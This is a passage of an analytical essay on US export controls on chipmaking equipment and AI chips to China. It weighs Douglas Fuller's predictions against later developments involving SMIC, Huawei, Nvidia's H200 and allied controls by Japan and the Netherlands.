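Fuller thought much less of the other changes made that October. Research fabs could still buy equipment, and the controls didn't cover most spare parts. The rules now covered machines "designed for" advanced nodes instead of machines "capable of" working at them, so a supplier could in theory sell a machine designed for an older node to a fab that would use it for a newer one. One industry source told him the revision was a "hot mess".

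### Fuller's scenarios and what happened

In November 2023 Fuller described what might happen to SMIC and CXMT under three licensing policies.

| American licensing | SMIC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Falls back from 7 nm to 14 nm as its machines wear out | Probably fails to reach 18 nm DRAM |
| Some licences | Keeps making 7 nm chips, perhaps expands, and might reach 5 nm | May reach 18 nm DRAM |
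| Loose | Makes advanced chips on a larger scale | Makes advanced DRAM on a larger scale |

He considered the first two much more likely than the third. Washington did tighten the rules again in December 2024, as Fuller recounts in his chapter of a 2026 report by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for the Dutch government. The new rules restricted high-bandwidth memory and more of the equipment for making DRAM. They also banned certain tools needed for multi-patterning, such as ion implanters, for any node, so a company could no longer get them by ordering them for an older fab.

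The December rules also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, so that American toolmakers could not avoid licensing by manufacturing in Southeast Asia. Fuller had written in the Danish brief that the October 2022 rules stopped SMIC from buying American machines made there. But in the 2026 chapter he says licence exemptions had kept the offshore route open and encouraged toolmakers to move more production offshore. He also says Washington had still been granting licences to Swaysure, a Chinese chipmaker rumoured to have strong links to Huawei.

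The result looks most like Fuller's middle scenario. SMIC has not fallen back to 14 nm and still makes more advanced chips by multi-patterning, despite poor yields. MERICS estimates a five-year lag, which would put SMIC somewhere near 5 nm, since TSMC was already making 5 nm chips in volume in early 2021. But the estimate is rough, and companies' node names are not exact measurements. CXMT's growth also fits the middle scenario better than the strict one. It may have benefited from the October 2023 revision, which he says loosened the limits on DRAM.

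The most costly restriction for SMIC is probably one that predates all the industry-wide rules. SMIC had bought an EUV machine from ASML, but the Dutch government held up delivery at the request of the first Trump administration. Without the machine, SMIC has to rely on multi-patterning, which raises its costs. The controls have therefore worked by Fuller's test, which is whether they raise costs, but they have not kept SMIC from passing Washington's own limit of 16/14 nm. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, which Fuller's test does not require.

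### Selling AI chips to China

Fuller has written mainly about chipmaking machines. He explained in 2023 that controls on machines could affect much more of the industry, and that others had already covered AI chips widely.

Fuller's 2026 chapter discusses three weaknesses in the AI chip controls before December 2024. Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad that used American chips. Smugglers could get the chips because the US restrictions covered sales to only a few countries. China could also still buy the technology for high-bandwidth memory. The December 2024 rules covered high-bandwidth memory but not rented computing power.

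The US government didn't address that until November 2026. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips could end up in China. Many American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

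Smuggling remains a problem. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that it had probably happened, according to the Associated Press's *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026).

The US has tightened and then loosened its limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China. Nvidia made its H20 chip weak enough to comply with US export rules, but the Trump administration halted exports without warning in April 2025, as ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* recounts. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Fuller's 2026 chapter mentions neither chip, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on either.

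In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export H200 chips to China case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new policy could allow exports of up to a million chips, but an American official told Congress in July that exports had been minimal. The Chinese government was also limiting purchases. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries had arrived, but that Chinese companies had to keep most of their permitted purchases outside the mainland.

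Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were then in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Each H200 a Chinese company buys may take an order away from a Chinese chipmaker, along with money the chipmaker could have spent on improving its own chips. Beijing's reluctance to let the H200 in suggests that Chinese officials take this risk seriously. But since Beijing controls the imports, it can admit enough chips to help its AI companies without giving up the home market.

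The case against the sales is that China is short of computing power and the H200 would supply it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. The stricter one ends H200 licences and cracks down on smuggling and rented computing power.

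| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In these figures, the effect of the stricter policy depends heavily on how fast output from China's own fabs grows. If it grows slowly, the stricter policy leaves the United States with 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030, instead of 5 times. If it grows quickly, the United States has 5 times as much instead of 3. Refusing to sell AI chips therefore achieves much more if the controls on chipmaking machines also work. The figures do not isolate the effect of H200 sales, because the stricter policy combines several measures.

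## Do controls push China to build its own tools, and how far should they reach?

Controls on chipmaking machines work only while China can't replace the machines, and they give China a strong reason to try. Fuller thinks the result depends largely on how many companies the controls hurt.

Fuller (2020), in *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face*, a report for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, warned that customers would look for other suppliers once they saw American tools as a political risk. In his 2021 article, he extended the warning, arguing that the push to replace American tools depends on how many Chinese firms Washington cuts off. If it cuts off only Huawei, most Chinese firms can still buy American tools and have little reason to help build substitutes. Foreign firms also have little reason to help, because they would be rebuilding a supply chain for one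 shrinking customer. But if Washington cuts off much of the Chinese industry, many chipmakers need substitutes at once, and foreign toolmakers can expect enough orders to justify the effort.

Fuller had already seen this happen on a small scale. After Washington put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, American suppliers left its factory while Japan's Tokyo Electron stayed. Fujian Jinhua still couldn't make chips without the American machines, but Tokyo Electron went on to tell other Chinese fabs that American equipment was politically risky. American companies said they lost sales as a result.

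In 2020 American toolmakers estimated that it would take four to six years to equip an advanced factory beyond the reach of the controls. The factory would still have used many machines from American companies, but these would have been made abroad without the American content that brought them under the controls. Fuller thought government subsidies could shorten that time. Industry insiders told him that Japanese toolmakers needed only two years to fill the gaps, and foundry managers allowed another 12 to 15 months to install and test the machines.

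The foundries and their equipment suppliers did not join forces to save Huawei's business. Fuller (2023) explains in *Navigating the Chip War* that neither group suffered much, because Apple and others placed large orders with the foundries as Huawei's orders ended. This supports his view that narrow controls provoke little resistance.

Some people wanted to go much further and restrict access to American design software and equipment to keep the whole Chinese industry several generations behind. Fuller conceded in 2020 that this might work for a while. But he thought American companies would bear the commercial cost, and Washington would struggle to justify cutting off firms such as Alibaba and Baidu, which often wanted advanced chips for innocent reasons. He also thought it would weaken the American hold on design software, because foundries that feared losing access might bring in a rival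 to the leading American vendors as insurance.

Fuller wrongly predicted that President Biden would not widen the controls, partly because Biden had chosen Gina Raimondo, who had criticised Huawei's listing, as commerce secretary. By Fuller's argument, the industry-wide controls of October 2022 should have led companies to start working together to replace American technology.

### How Huawei responded

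*Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, traces Huawei's preparations to 2012, when a US House committee published a hostile report on the company. Huawei's stocks of raw materials, which include electronic components, grew by more than 86% between 2017 and 2018, well before its rush of orders to TSMC in 2020.

Huawei also invested in suppliers. In 2019, before its listing, it set up an investment company called Hubble, although it had previously avoided investing in other firms. Hubble has since invested in at least 100 start-ups, including suppliers of lithography equipment and of the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires.

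Building factories proved harder. In 2020 Huawei was planning a plant in Shanghai that a state-owned research centre would run with Chinese equipment. It was meant to make 28 nm chips by the end of 2021 and 20 nm chips a year later. An analysis that Fuller cites gave 2026 as the earliest date for even a 90 nm factory with only Chinese tools. In September 2023 Fuller reported that Huawei had never built a factory it had planned with the lithography company SMEE, and that an unofficial Huawei factory in Dongguan was still an empty shell.

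Huawei had made more progress by 2026. In his chapter for Qiao-Franco and colleagues, Fuller links it to four newer chipmakers, Swaysure, Pengxinxu, Pengxinwei and SiEn, and says it may own stakes in all but SiEn. Huawei also works with the main Chinese toolmakers involved with these companies. According to Balbontin, the central and Shenzhen governments have given Huawei more than $30 billion to buy and build chip plants. Fuller still thinks it is unclear whether these efforts will produce an independent supply chain.

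### Why toolmakers are not like satellite makers

China built its own satellite industry in response to US restrictions on sales of satellite technology. In his September 2023 brief for DIIS, Fuller explains why he doubts that China will do the same with chipmaking tools.

China's satellite makers could still find foreign partners outside the United States. Their industry also suited large state-owned organisations that do most of the work in-house and pursue a goal set from above. Chinese toolmakers have neither advantage. The technology they need is concentrated in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all restrict it. They also lack leading customers to learn from, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel have little reason to work with small suppliers whose products lag behind.

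Fuller cites a survey by the bank UBS in which 70% of respondents rated Chinese equipment worse than foreign equipment on stability, precision and reliability. Almost all respondents (97%) expected Chinese toolmakers to break through in non-critical equipment, but only 3% expected this in critical equipment within three years.

In November 2023 Fuller warned of a "Galapagos effect", named after the islands whose animals evolved in isolation. Chinese toolmakers that can sell only to Chinese fabs may lose touch with what the leading companies are learning and fall further behind. He said whether this happens depends on how strict the controls are.

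The weakness in this argument is that isolation also gives Chinese toolmakers customers. Fuller himself suggests in the same article that Chinese chipmakers might lose interest in local tools, apart from cheap non-critical ones, if loose licensing became normal. One of these captive customers is SMIC, which is behind TSMC but advanced enough to teach a toolmaker a good deal.

Fuller's 2023 argument also seems to contradict his 2021 argument, but the two can be reconciled. In 2021 he warned that broad controls would lead companies to work together to replace American technology, and he expected much of the help to come from foreign companies. In 2023 he argued that Chinese toolmakers were too isolated to do this, but by then Japan and the Netherlands had joined the controls. Broad controls are therefore most likely to create rivals when the United States imposes them alone.

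### Did the sanctions make Huawei stronger?

Balbontin argues that the controls backfired by making Huawei more innovative and costing American companies at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. After losing access to Google's software, Huawei released its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which now runs on more than a billion devices. Huawei's recovery in market share has been more mixed.

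| Huawei's share of the world market | Earlier figure | Low point | Latest figure in *Backfire* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 20% (2019) | Almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Smartphone processors | 16% (mid-2020) | Zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |
| Radio equipment for mobile networks | 30% (2016) | Not given | At least 31% |

Huawei also depends more on its home market, which provided 59% of its revenue in 2019 and 71% in 2024. It relies less on American suppliers than it did, but its phone and phone-chip businesses are much smaller. If it began preparing in 2012, as Balbontin believes, it would probably have become somewhat more independent even without the controls. The $33 billion is an estimate of what Huawei would otherwise have bought, based on the third of its operating costs that it used to spend on American suppliers.

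AI chips offer stronger evidence that controls can help a Chinese rival. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* points out that Nvidia used to dominate the Chinese market and that Chinese developers built their software around its platform. Huawei has gained most from Nvidia's troubles there, and it has used the demand to expand production and improve its chips. But it needs factories to make them, so the controls on chipmaking machines limit how much of Nvidia's business it can take.

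In 2026 Fuller added an argument against decoupling, warning that it may create Chinese interests that favour more of it. His example is the toolmaker NAURA. When China restricts exports of rare earths, NAURA can still buy them cheaply at home while its foreign competitors pay more. Companies like this have little reason to campaign for freer trade.

But Fuller's own research suggests that such companies have limited political influence. He looked for evidence that Chinese firms had shaped policy on export controls and found very little. In March 2020, for example, the Huawei executive Eric Xu suggested that China might retaliate against American chip companies. China published rules for a blacklist of foreign firms that September, but the commerce ministry had already announced its plan for the list in May 2019, before Xu spoke. NAURA's interests may therefore matter mainly because they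 give officials who already favour self-reliance fewer objections to overcome.

### Why the allies matter

Japan and the Netherlands make many of the machines that could replace American ones, so controls that those two countries don't join may just move sales from American companies to their competitors. Balbontin gives the example of Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing equipment. When Teradyne could no longer supply Huawei, Huawei turned to Teradyne's Japanese competitor, Advantest. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43% in 2020 to 58% in 2024, while Teradyne's fell by roughly the same amount. Huawei's orders may explain only part of that change, but the example shows why Balbontin wants Washington to apply controls "jointly with allies, or not at all".

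Washington has strong leverage over ASML because the company's most advanced machines contain American technology, notably a light source from ASML's subsidiary Cymer. Fuller thought in July 2023 that the United States therefore did not strictly need Dutch cooperation, but that it needed more help from Japan, which has many toolmakers.

International agreements give Washington less power. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on technology with military uses, covers EUV machines. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons, explains that each member decides for itself what to sell. Russia is a member, and the agreement names no target country. Washington used the agreement to press the Dutch government over SMIC's EUV machine, but the Dutch were not obliged to agree.

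Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch controls followed at the start of 2024. The think tank CSIS found in *Balancing the Ledger* that both were narrower than the American controls. Japan required licences for 23 types of technology but did not single out China or keep a list of restricted companies. Neither country copied the American practice of controlling goods made abroad, so their companies could still supply China through foreign subsidiaries. Fuller thought Japanese licences were easy to get and noted that exports from Japan stayed strong after its controls took effect.

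In October 2023, Washington claimed jurisdiction over lithography machines with any American content. Fuller called this the "ugly unilateral side" of the joint controls, because Washington was telling ASML and Japan's Nikon that it could veto their sales.

The American rules of December 2024 treated allies unequally. Washington fully exempted equipment made in Japan and the Netherlands from its new foreign direct product rule and partly exempted equipment from Britain, Australia and most of the European Union, but gave South Korea and Taiwan no exemption. Fuller draws attention to these two because South Korea makes some chipmaking equipment and, as a Taiwanese official told him in October 2024, Chinese toolmakers are recruiting in Taiwan. Controls on equipment do little to stop recruitment, so Washington needs Taiwan's help with that too.

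In 2020, Fuller proposed winning over the Dutch by making sure that ASML had other customers. The prospects looked good because TSMC planned to invest $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021, Korean companies planned to spend $18.9 billion on chip factories, and the EU was proposing subsidies.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* is less optimistic about allied unity. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom. They shared an enemy and traded relatively little with it, yet companies still broke the rules. In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered quieter propellers on Soviet submarines. Investigators found that Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union the advanced milling machinery used to make them. Today America's allies feel less threatened by China than the United States does, and they have more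 to lose from restricting trade with it.

### How far should the controls reach?

In 2020 Fuller advised Washington to take Huawei off the Entity List or at least license sales to it, and to spend more on American factories, research and training. If the United States was determined to keep the newest processes out of Chinese fabs, he recommended that it and its allies control only equipment exports. Chinese companies could still have advanced chips made by TSMC or Samsung, so fewer of them would want to replace American technology.

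By September 2023 Fuller was willing to keep the much broader controls Washington had introduced, but he opposed extending them to mature nodes. He called such an extension "excessively punitive mission creep" and thought China would fail to catch up even without it.

One good argument for wider controls is that SMIC's orders through its older fabs suggest a rule limited to advanced fabs is easy to evade. Washington accepted part of this argument in December 2024, when it banned certain tools for any node. In his 2026 chapter, Fuller describes the ban as a response to a real problem and does not object to it.

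Older technology can also have military value. American officials faced this question in the 1970s. The Bucy Report of 1976 urged them to control the knowledge needed to design and make products rather than the products themselves. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that restrictions on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The CIA later found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of chips.

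Controls on mature-node equipment might also slow China's state-backed expansion in older chips, which CSIS warns could threaten Western manufacturers' profits.

But a general ban on tools for mature nodes would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they are best able to serve. Japanese and Dutch companies would also lose more business, which would make their governments less willing to cooperate. Fuller's argument about scope is therefore a better reason for restraint than his complaint that wider controls would be punitive. The scope argument applies less to a ban on a few tools that help with advanced chips, because mature fabs could still buy most of their equipment abroad.

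Fuller's 2026 advice to the Dutch government aims to keep trade open. He recommends talking directly to Beijing because he thinks Chinese companies have little political influence. He also wants the government to support ASML's continuing business in China and its public commitment to the Chinese market. This could ease China's fear of losing access to good lithography machines and slow any countermeasures that would hurt Dutch companies.

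Finally, Fuller recommends strengthening the Chinese interests that gain from trade. Rare-earth processors lose sales when Beijing restricts exports, and many other industries depend on foreign customers. He considers the officials responsible for those industries the most important audience, which fits his view that companies have little say.

Continued ASML sales could also reduce demand for Chinese lithography machines, by the same logic as his remark about loose licensing. But ASML's machines could help SMIC make advanced chips, so the benefit depends on which models ASML sells and who uses them. The Dutch government can't decide this alone. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the second Trump administration has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in Chinese fabs.
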